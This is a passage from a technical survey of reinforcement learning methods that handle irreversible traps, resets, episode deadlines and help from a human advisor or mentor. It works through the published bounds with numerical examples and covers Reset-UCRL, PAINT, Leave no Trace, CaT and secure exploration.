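In the middle row, a robot that always takes the risky route has no regret in reward but needs a reset every eleven steps on average, which is why resets need a separate account. In the last row, more reward means more resets, so no single policy is best. Dai then looks for Pareto-optimal policies, those that cannot do better on one account without doing worse on the other, but only when the transition probabilities are known.

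A reset-equipped MDP is communicating, so UCRL2 and its regret bound apply directly. But UCRL2 would also be optimistic about the reset action and would try it in many states to learn its effect. Dai's algorithm, Reset-UCRL, models the effect of a reset as known with certainty, which removes this reason to try it. In a simulation, Reset-UCRL earned more reward with fewer resets than UCRL2 and a refined version of UCRL2. It never reset once it reached the part of the MDP with the highest gain, although it had no prior information about where that part was. The evidence is thin, since Dai shows only typical runs on one MDP and gives no bound on the number of resets.

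### Continuing from where the last episode ended

Most of the algorithms described so far also need a reset after every episode, even if nothing went wrong. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) removes this requirement. In its setting, an episode lasts H steps, and the next one begins wherever the robot is. A reset occurs only if the robot enters a state from which a person would have to rescue it, and the robot doesn't know these states in advance. After a rescue, it receives no more reward in that episode and starts the next one in a state drawn from an unknown distribution.

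Nguyen and Cheng bound the expected number of resets over K episodes and the total regret in reward against the best policy that never needs a reset. They treat each episode as a constrained problem in which the learner maximises its reward subject to a reset probability of zero.

The starting states complicate this, because they depend on what the learner did before. With a limit above zero, the right behaviour in one place can depend on where the episode began. Suppose the limit were 10%, and at a junction the robot could take a turn that earns more but always ends in a reset. If the robot starts somewhere that leads it to the junction half the time, it may take the turn on 20% of its visits, but if it starts at the junction, it may do so only 10% of the time. With a limit of zero, it must never take the turn, wherever it starts. Nguyen and Cheng prove that a single policy is then best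 for every starting state from which the robot can avoid a reset. It maximises reward using only the actions that, in each state, keep the probability of a reset as low as possible.

The method finds this policy through a game between two players. One picks the robot's policy and scores the expected reward minus λ times the probability of a reset. The other sets λ, the penalty for a reset, for each starting state. After an episode, the second player raises λ if the model still predicts resets from that episode's starting state, so λ adapts to the task, unlike J.

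If both players have sublinear regret in this game, the robot's regret and its number of resets are sublinear too. The argument for resets compares two penalties, λ̂ and λ̂ + 1, where λ̂ is high enough that no policy gains by risking a reset. Raising the penalty by 1 lowers a policy's score by exactly its reset probability. Summed over all episodes, this difference is the expected number of resets, and the two players' regrets bound it.

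How high the price has to go depends on how rare the resets are. If a risky policy earns 3 more per episode than the best reset-free one and needs a reset with probability 0.1, the price must reach 30. With a probability of 0.001 it must reach 3,000. This matters for the guarantee. Nguyen and Cheng give an algorithm for linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. It overestimates rewards and underestimates the risk of a reset where data are scarce. Both its regret and its number of resets are at most of the order of

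(B + 1) · √(d³H⁴K),

leaving out logarithms, where B is a known upper limit on the prices. Rare resets thus make the bound weaker, even though they mean less work for the crew.

For an ordinary finite MDP, d is S · A, which is 68 in the gridworld with 17 states and four actions. With 50-step episodes, the square root is then about 1.4 million times √K. An episode contains at most one reset, so K episodes contain at most K resets, and the bound falls below K only after about 2 × 10¹² episodes, even without the factor B + 1. The rate matters more than the numbers, since Nguyen and Cheng present the algorithm as a proof of concept and know of no earlier reset-free method with a guarantee.

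The guarantee requires that the robot could avoid a reset in every episode, not just the first, whatever state it starts from. Suppose that, as in Heaven or Hell, the robot first faces two doors, one safe and one leading to the pit. A crew pulls it out of the pit but always sets it down on a narrow sill, from which every move leads back into the pit. At first the robot could avoid a reset by taking the safe door, but it cannot know which door that is. In one of the two possible buildings, it therefore picks the wrong door with probability at least one half, and from then on it needs a reset in every episode.

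The warehouse also fails the requirement, because both *ledge* and *corridor* can end in a trap. Adding the action *wait* would satisfy the requirement but wouldn't be helpful, because waiting would be the only reset-free policy at Start, so a robot that never moved would have no regret and no resets.

People also have to notice every trap. If nobody rescues the robot from Closet, the next episode begins there and has zero regret, because the best policy would be just as stuck. Nguyen and Cheng exclude this case by treating every bad absorbing state as one that triggers a reset.

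### When no reset can undo the harm

All of this assumes that a reset is available, even if using it carries a penalty. Kosoy gives spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as examples where a reset may be unavailable and a simulator may leave out important details. Plaut and colleagues similarly note that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Learners designed for episodes are a poor fit for such tasks because, as Kosoy observes, they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

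Without resets, a learner needs a way to find out about traps other than falling into them. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) lets the learner request a roll-out, a trial run of a policy that the learner specifies. The learner sees the resulting transitions without facing their consequences. A faithful simulator or an expendable second robot could provide such runs.

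The learner asks only when it needs the information. In a large class of MDPs with traps, its regret after T steps is on the order of √T, and it requests only about log(T) transitions. Maillard and colleagues call this measure active regret. Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bound also contains a quantity that depends on the environment. On small gridworlds, the algorithm did better than UCRL and R-Max, another well-known optimistic method.

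A calculation separate from their proof shows why a logarithm can be enough. Suppose a dangerous action leads to a trap with probability at least 0.1 each time it is tried. The learner can lose up to T in reward by making a mistake, so the chance of overlooking the danger should be at most 1/T. The chance that n trials of the action all miss the trap is at most 0.9ⁿ, so 132 trials are enough for a million steps, and 263 for a million million. If the danger could be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of trials would be enough, which is also why learning the graph required p_min.

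### Delegating to an advisor

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner at each step either acts itself or delegates to a human advisor, who chooses the action while the learner watches. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some ε. An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform badly, for example by acting at random in a world without traps, so a learner that always delegated could have high regret.

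The learner begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible environment and how the advisor would behave in it. At regular intervals, the learner draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before every action, it checks whether the advisor could have taken that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true. Otherwise, the learner delegates. The check gets easier to pass as the learner drops hypotheses that have become very improbable.

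In Heaven or Hell, the advisor takes β in World 1 and α in World 2. Neither action passes the check, so the learner delegates its first step. The advisor's choice shows which world it is, and the learner needs no further help.

Kosoy measures regret with a discount factor γ, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about T = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Total regret is at most on the order of T^(3/4), and with high probability the learner delegates about T^(1/4) times. If the constants were 1, a horizon of 10,000 steps would mean a regret of about 1,000 and about ten delegations.

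The regret bound includes a factor of the number of hypotheses raised to the power 3/2. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who picks an optimal action one time in ten, the bound is no better than the trivial one until the horizon exceeds 32 million steps, even if mistakes outside traps lose almost no reward and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The guarantee also requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses. If no hypothesis includes a closet door that locks, the safety check may let the learner walk into the closet.

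### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and don't require a list of hypotheses. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same picture twice, so it cannot ask the mentor about every state. Their learner instead relies on the mentor's action in one state being nearly as good in nearby states. States are points in an n-dimensional space, and if the learner copies an action from a state at distance x, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's own choice by at most L · x, where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

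At each step, the learner predicts what the mentor would do. If the mentor has already taken that action in a state within distance ε of the current one, the learner takes it too. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the demonstrated action. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. In Heaven or Hell, the learner has no earlier demonstrations, so it asks before its first step.

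The guarantee requires the total added risk to be small. A wrong prediction can add at most L · ε to the chance of a catastrophe, because the mentor approved the same action in a nearby state. Suppose the states are points on a floor, so that n = 2, and T is a million. The algorithm then sets ε to 0.01 and makes about ten wrong predictions, apart from a factor for the complexity of the mentor's policy, which together add a risk of about 0.1 · L. A catastrophe can reduce the total reward by up to a million, which gives a regret of about 100,000 · L. The total risk shrinks as T grows, so the average regret per step tends to zero.

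In general, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For a million steps and constants of 1, the three kinds of help compare as follows:

| Work | Help | Regret | Amount of help | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maillard and colleagues | trial runs of a chosen policy | 1,000 | 14 transitions | the best policy |
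| Kosoy | an advisor acts | 32,000 | 32 delegations | the best policy |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 2 | a mentor demonstrates an action | 100,000 | 100,000 questions | the mentor |

The first two need much less help largely because they assume finitely many states. The guarantees in the last column also differ. Kosoy's learner can outperform its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their learner approaches the mentor's performance, so it may wait at Start forever if the mentor does. Their comparison is otherwise strict because the mentor and the learner run separately from the same start, and time lost in a trap counts in full.

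The number of questions rises quickly with the dimension. With n = 10, the formula gives 534,000 questions in a million steps, and with n = 1,000 the learner would ask a question at 99% of steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that recorded demonstrations could replace many of the questions. The learner also has to measure the distance between states without error. For a robot with a camera, this means recognising every unfamiliar situation, which no existing method does reliably.

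## Deadlines and resets in neural-network reinforcement learning

A robot that steers by camera cannot count how often each action led from one state to another, because its states hardly ever repeat. Neural-network methods instead train a network to estimate, from the current image, how much reward the robot can still expect. These methods have no matrix Q from which to compute a deadline and no finite graph to search for traps. Engineers choose the deadline by trial and error or let it grow during training, and a second network often decides when to reset. Such methods rarely have a regret bound, so most of the evidence for them is experimental.

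### When running out of time looks like failure

Many of these learners use bootstrapping, which means that they update one estimate with the help of another. After moving from s to s′ and receiving the reward r, the learner shifts its estimate V(s) towards

r + γ · V(s′),

where γ is the discount factor. If the task is over at s′, nothing more can follow, and the target is r alone. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong when a learner also uses r alone after a deadline has interrupted it.

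Suppose a patrolling robot earns 1 per step while it keeps moving, and γ is 0.99. The true value is 100. If every episode stops after 200 steps and the input image does not show how many steps have passed, one update in 200 has a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99V. The estimate V then settles where V = 1 + 0.995 · 0.99 · V, at about 67. With 50-step episodes, it settles at about 34.

The error can also change which action looks best. Pardo and colleagues built a gridworld with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, the robot starts in a random cell, and an episode lasts three steps at most. If we apply their formula to a cell five moves from the large goal and two from the small one, the estimates are:

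| What the learner does at a timeout | Heading for the large goal | Heading for the small goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treats it as the end of the task | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| Bootstraps from the interrupted state | 43.1 | 17.8 |

In their test, the learner that treated timeouts as endings always went for the nearest goal. The learner that bootstrapped at timeouts learned to go for the large goal from everywhere, although no training episode was long enough for a five-move trip. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of only 200 steps, and with bootstrapping at timeouts it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

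If the task ends at the deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the learner the remaining time as an input. In one of their examples, there is a single safe state and a trap. Staying safe gives a reward of 0, jumping into the trap gives 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. A learner with a clock can find the best plan, which is to stay safe until the last step and then jump. Similarly, the hopping robot with a clock and a limit of 300 steps threw itself forward at the end to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A clock is therefore the wrong input for a robot that has to keep working after training, because the robot learns to enter traps that are harmless only because of the deadline.

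Majumdar and colleagues' learner avoids both errors. It records only the transitions it observes, so a timeout adds nothing to its model, and it plans without a time limit.

Many neural-network learners also store old transitions and train on random samples of them. Timeouts occur in different places as the robot improves, so stored timeouts become misleading. In an earlier gridworld test with a 200-step limit, learning got much worse as the store grew. When Pardo and colleagues repeated the test with bootstrapping at timeouts, the size of the store made almost no difference.

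Bootstrapping corrects the target, but the robot still gets no data about places it never reaches before the deadline. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting episodes in many different states, which is easy in a simulator but laborious in a warehouse.

An unlisted trap causes another difficulty. In Closet, each target is γ times the state's current estimate, so an overestimate shrinks only through the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, halving it takes about 700 updates, and with γ = 1 it never shrinks. Treating timeouts as failures would lower the estimate for Closet, but it would also lower the estimates for every slow route that works.

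### Letting episodes grow during training

In *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2025) start with short episodes and lengthen them as learning progresses. Their learners act in teams, which have so many joint states and actions that it is very hard to estimate directly which states are traps.

They argue for short episodes because a robot that enters a trap stays there, so the probability that it is still outside one can only fall with each step. Ending episodes earlier therefore raises the average probability over the episode. If the robot enters a trap with probability 0.1 on each step, it spends on average 59% of its time outside traps in 10-step episodes and 18% in 50-step episodes. For the same total number of steps, the shorter episodes give more than three times as much useful data.

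By this measure, however, one-step episodes would be best, even though they would teach the robot almost nothing. Yoo and colleagues also argue that shorter episodes reduce regret, but their proof uses the share of time spent in traps as if it were the probability of entering one. In the example, shortening episodes from 50 steps to 10 lowers the share from 82% to 41%, but the probability of entering a trap stays at 0.1 per step.

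Their method, AELA, uses the entropy of the learner's action probabilities to decide when to lengthen episodes. Entropy is high when many actions have similar probabilities and low when one action is much more likely than the rest. The learner records one entropy value per episode. In most of the tests, it fitted a straight line to the latest 300 values after every 300 episodes, and lengthened the deadline by one step if the line sloped downwards. Going from 50 to 150 steps would therefore take at least 30,000 episodes, or about three million steps. The deadline never shrinks and never exceeds the task's original length.

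This rule depends on how settled the policy is, whereas the deadline of Majumdar and colleagues depends on how long the policy needs to reach the goal. The rule also uses only the sign of the slope, so if the entropy fluctuated around a constant level, the line would slope downwards about half the time and the deadline would keep growing without any progress.

Yoo and colleagues added AELA to two standard methods for training teams, VDN and QMIX, and tested them in battles from the video game StarCraft II. In two easy scenarios, the methods won nearly every battle with or without AELA, but learned faster with it. In two hard scenarios, QMIX won almost no battles without AELA but far more with it. These results are medians over five runs. In a separate hunting game, eight predators earned 10 points when at least two of them caught a prey together and lost points for catching one alone. AELA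 sped up learning when the penalty was 2. When the penalty was 4, QMIX failed with or without AELA, and only VDN learned to hunt well.

In one of the hard battles, six units face eight stronger ones, and a good strategy is for a few units to lure some of the enemies away while the others fight the rest. QMIX fell into a trap by learning a failed version of this strategy, in which one unit ran off and nobody followed. After step 38 the rest of the team was dead, and the survivor could no longer win. This fits the explanation that short episodes help by cutting out hopeless endings. But Yoo and colleagues compared AELA only with full-length episodes, so a fixed short deadline, or one that lengthened on a set schedule, might have done as well.

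### Ending the episode at a violation

A sensor can check some limits at every step, such as a limit on the force in a robot's joints, so these limits don't require a list of unsafe states. The method in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the episode as soon as the learner breaks a limit. An ideal policy never breaks one, so the learner does not need to know how to continue afterwards. Ending early also shortens episodes and leaves the learner fewer policies to search.

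Whether ending the episode discourages violations depends on the rewards. If each step gives a reward of −1 and Dock is ten steps away, a robot that finishes the trip gets −10, but one that drives onto the walkway on its first step gets −1. The robot then scores higher by breaking the rule, unless the designer adds a penalty.

*CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", warns that ending the episode at every violation can make the learner too cautious to explore. Its authors make the ending a matter of probability. For each constraint i, let c_i be the size of the current violation, c_i^max a running estimate of the largest recent one, and p_i^max a probability that the designer chooses. The probability of ending is

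δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of p_i^max · c_i / c_i^max,

with the fraction limited to 1. If p_i^max is 0.5 and a joint exceeds its limit by 40% of the largest recent violation, δ is 0.2. The learner then values all later rewards at 80% of their usual amount. After ten such steps in a row, only about 11% is left. As the robot improves, c_i^max falls, so the learner still notices small violations late in training.

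*CaT* distinguishes this kind of ending from a reset because it only removes future reward from the learner's calculation, while the robot continues in the simulation. Unlike a reset action, it therefore does not limit how long the robot spends violating constraints during training.

The method is still used for robots that walk and handle objects at the same time, for instance in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025). *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that taking the largest value makes the penalty depend only on the worst violation. A robot that breaks five limits at once therefore gains nothing by correcting the four lesser violations first.

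### Learning when to ask for a reset

If a person has to carry out each reset, the robot should request one only when necessary. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains two policies together, one that performs the task and one that brings the robot back to the start. When the second policy's estimated value drops below a threshold, the robot stops the task and returns to the start while it still can. A person has to reset it only if the return fails.

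A higher threshold makes the robot turn back earlier. In a simulated pushing task, a threshold of 80 let the learner reach nearly the same reward with 33% fewer manual resets. In a task with a simulated runner near a cliff, a threshold of 10 prevented 69% of manual resets. (The term used in the text is "early aborts", but the method used for comparison makes no early aborts, so this presumably means resets.) Turning back early may also speed up learning, because the robot spends less time stuck and waiting for help.

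PAINT, the method in *When to Ask for Help*, trains a network to predict whether the robot could still get back from its current state. The labels come from a person, through the binary search described earlier. When the predicted probability falls below 0.5, the robot asks for a reset. It also learns to avoid such states, because the learner gives them the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

as if the robot received slightly less than the worst possible reward for ever. With a cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this value is −110, while no other policy can do worse than −100. Getting stuck is then never a way to save costs. (The appendix gives ε as −0.1 for two tasks. In the printed formula that would make a trap better than the worst reward, so the sign is probably a slip.)

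The results of three simulated tasks, averaged over five runs, were:

| Task | What the robot cannot undo | Resets | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a mug in its place | dropping the mug outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | dropping the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | flipping onto its back | about 750 | 8,748 |

In the first two tasks, this is about one reset per 25,000 steps, whereas the ordinary learner had one every 1,000 or 2,000 steps. *Leave no Trace* and the label-free method of Grinsztajn and colleagues needed many more resets than PAINT. A learner that could not ask for help used only ten resets but made no real progress. In the running task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a method that received a label at each of three million steps.

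PAINT leaves the robot in traps longer than it has to. After asking for help, the robot takes random actions for another 300 to 500 steps before the reset, to collect examples of states from which it cannot return. In the mug task, 80 resets with 300 extra steps each add up to 24,000 steps, or roughly 1% of training. In a maze, the robot learned more slowly without these extra steps.

The trigger affects the success rate as well as the number of resets. In the mug task, PAINT succeeded almost every time. When the learner assumed that all unlabeled states were reversible instead of using the network's predictions, it asked for about as many resets but succeeded only about 60% of the time. A trigger that used low estimated value instead of predicted reversibility halved the number of resets, but its final success rate was also much lower.

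In the maze, the network wrongly flagged every open area off the path to the goal as irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* counts this as an advantage, because the robot then explores less of the maze. But the robot started with ten demonstrations of the task. Without them, the same error could close off the best route, as the wrongly flagged aisles did in the warehouse. The network can also label an irreversible state as reversible, which leaves the robot stuck without asking for help. This is most likely if the robot meets its first trap late in training. In the first two tasks, a scheduled reset every 200,000 or 100,000 steps would eventually free it, but the running task had no such deadline.

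*When to Ask for Help* does prove a guarantee. If the network's prediction is wrong by at most δ in every state, the resulting policy loses at most

2δ · (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0, an error of 0.01 permits a loss of 200, although the highest possible value is 100. The bound becomes informative only when δ is below 0.005 in every state, including those the robot has never visited.

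### Falling less often

Resets and deadlines shorten each failure, but in some tasks the number of failures is the problem. Suppose the robot has to make 25 correct moves in a row to cross a bridge, and half of the moves available at each point lead off the edge. A robot that moves at random gets across about once in 34 million attempts, even with an instant reset after every fall.

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues call this combination of many traps and a distant reward the "bridge effect" in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They propose a condition on exploration called security. If an action leads to a trap with probability p, the learner may choose it with probability at most 1 − p. The learner does not know p, so it learns a second value function, q_e, from an artificial reward of −1 for each bad ending and 0 for everything else, without discounting.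 The exact q_e(s, a) is minus the lowest probability of a bad ending that any policy can achieve after action a. Choosing each action with probability at most 1 + q_e(s, a) then satisfies the condition.

*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application, describes a simple version called the secure random walk. The robot starts with q_e = 0 for every action and chooses actions with probability proportional to 1 + q_e, so all moves on the bridge are equally likely at first. Each fall lowers the weight of the move that caused it, so the robot tends to get further before it falls again. On a bridge of length 25, the method learned to cross in fewer than 3,000 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning with three common ways of exploring needed millions of episodes on much shorter bridges and, by the application's estimate, would need tens of millions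 on this one. Fatemi and colleagues also tested the secure random walk on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The condition is impossible to meet where every action is risky. If a robot has two ways forward and each leads to a trap with probability 0.6, the condition limits the probability of choosing each to 0.4, but the two must add up to 1. The secure random walk then chooses each with probability 0.5. The method also needs every trap to eventually end badly, since q_e changes only after a bad ending. A robot in Closet waits until the deadline and never receives the −1 unless the designer counts a timeout as a bad ending, which would again confuse slow routes with failed ones.

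*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the same idea to medical treatments. Errors in q_e weaken the guarantee. If the estimate understates a risk λ by a fraction ε, the limit on the probability of choosing the action rises from 1 − λ to 1 − (1 − ε)λ. For a treatment with a risk of 0.9 and an error of 20%, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.28.

A learner can also be too careful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) trains a recovery policy that takes over when the robot is about to enter a trap. It judges the danger of a state by what the best recovery policy could do there, which leaves more room for exploration than earlier work, which judged it by what the current task policy would do. If the task policy is clumsy enough to fall off a wide ledge, the earlier approach rates the ledge as dangerous, so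 the learner stays away and never improves.

This method discounts future failures, so it works less well when a robot can survive for a long time in a trap. A safe state has a danger value of 0, while a trap in which the robot fails within H steps has a value of at least γ^(H−1). With γ = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.39 for H = 10 but only 0.006 for H = 50, and a small estimation error could hide a difference of 0.006. The undiscounted q_e avoids this problem because its gap between safe states and traps does not depend on how long the robot takes to fail.

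Newer exploration methods do not necessarily avoid traps. SUN, the method of Yang and colleagues, scores each possible goal by dividing its estimated reachability by the number of earlier visits. A goal the robot cannot reach scores 0, however new it is. The score does not depend on whether the robot can get back. A room the robot cannot leave, with a reachability of 0.5 and five visits, scores 0.1, while a familiar corridor with a reachability of 0.9 and a hundred visits scores 0.009. The robot therefore heads for the room and, if it gets in, is stuck there until the episode ends.
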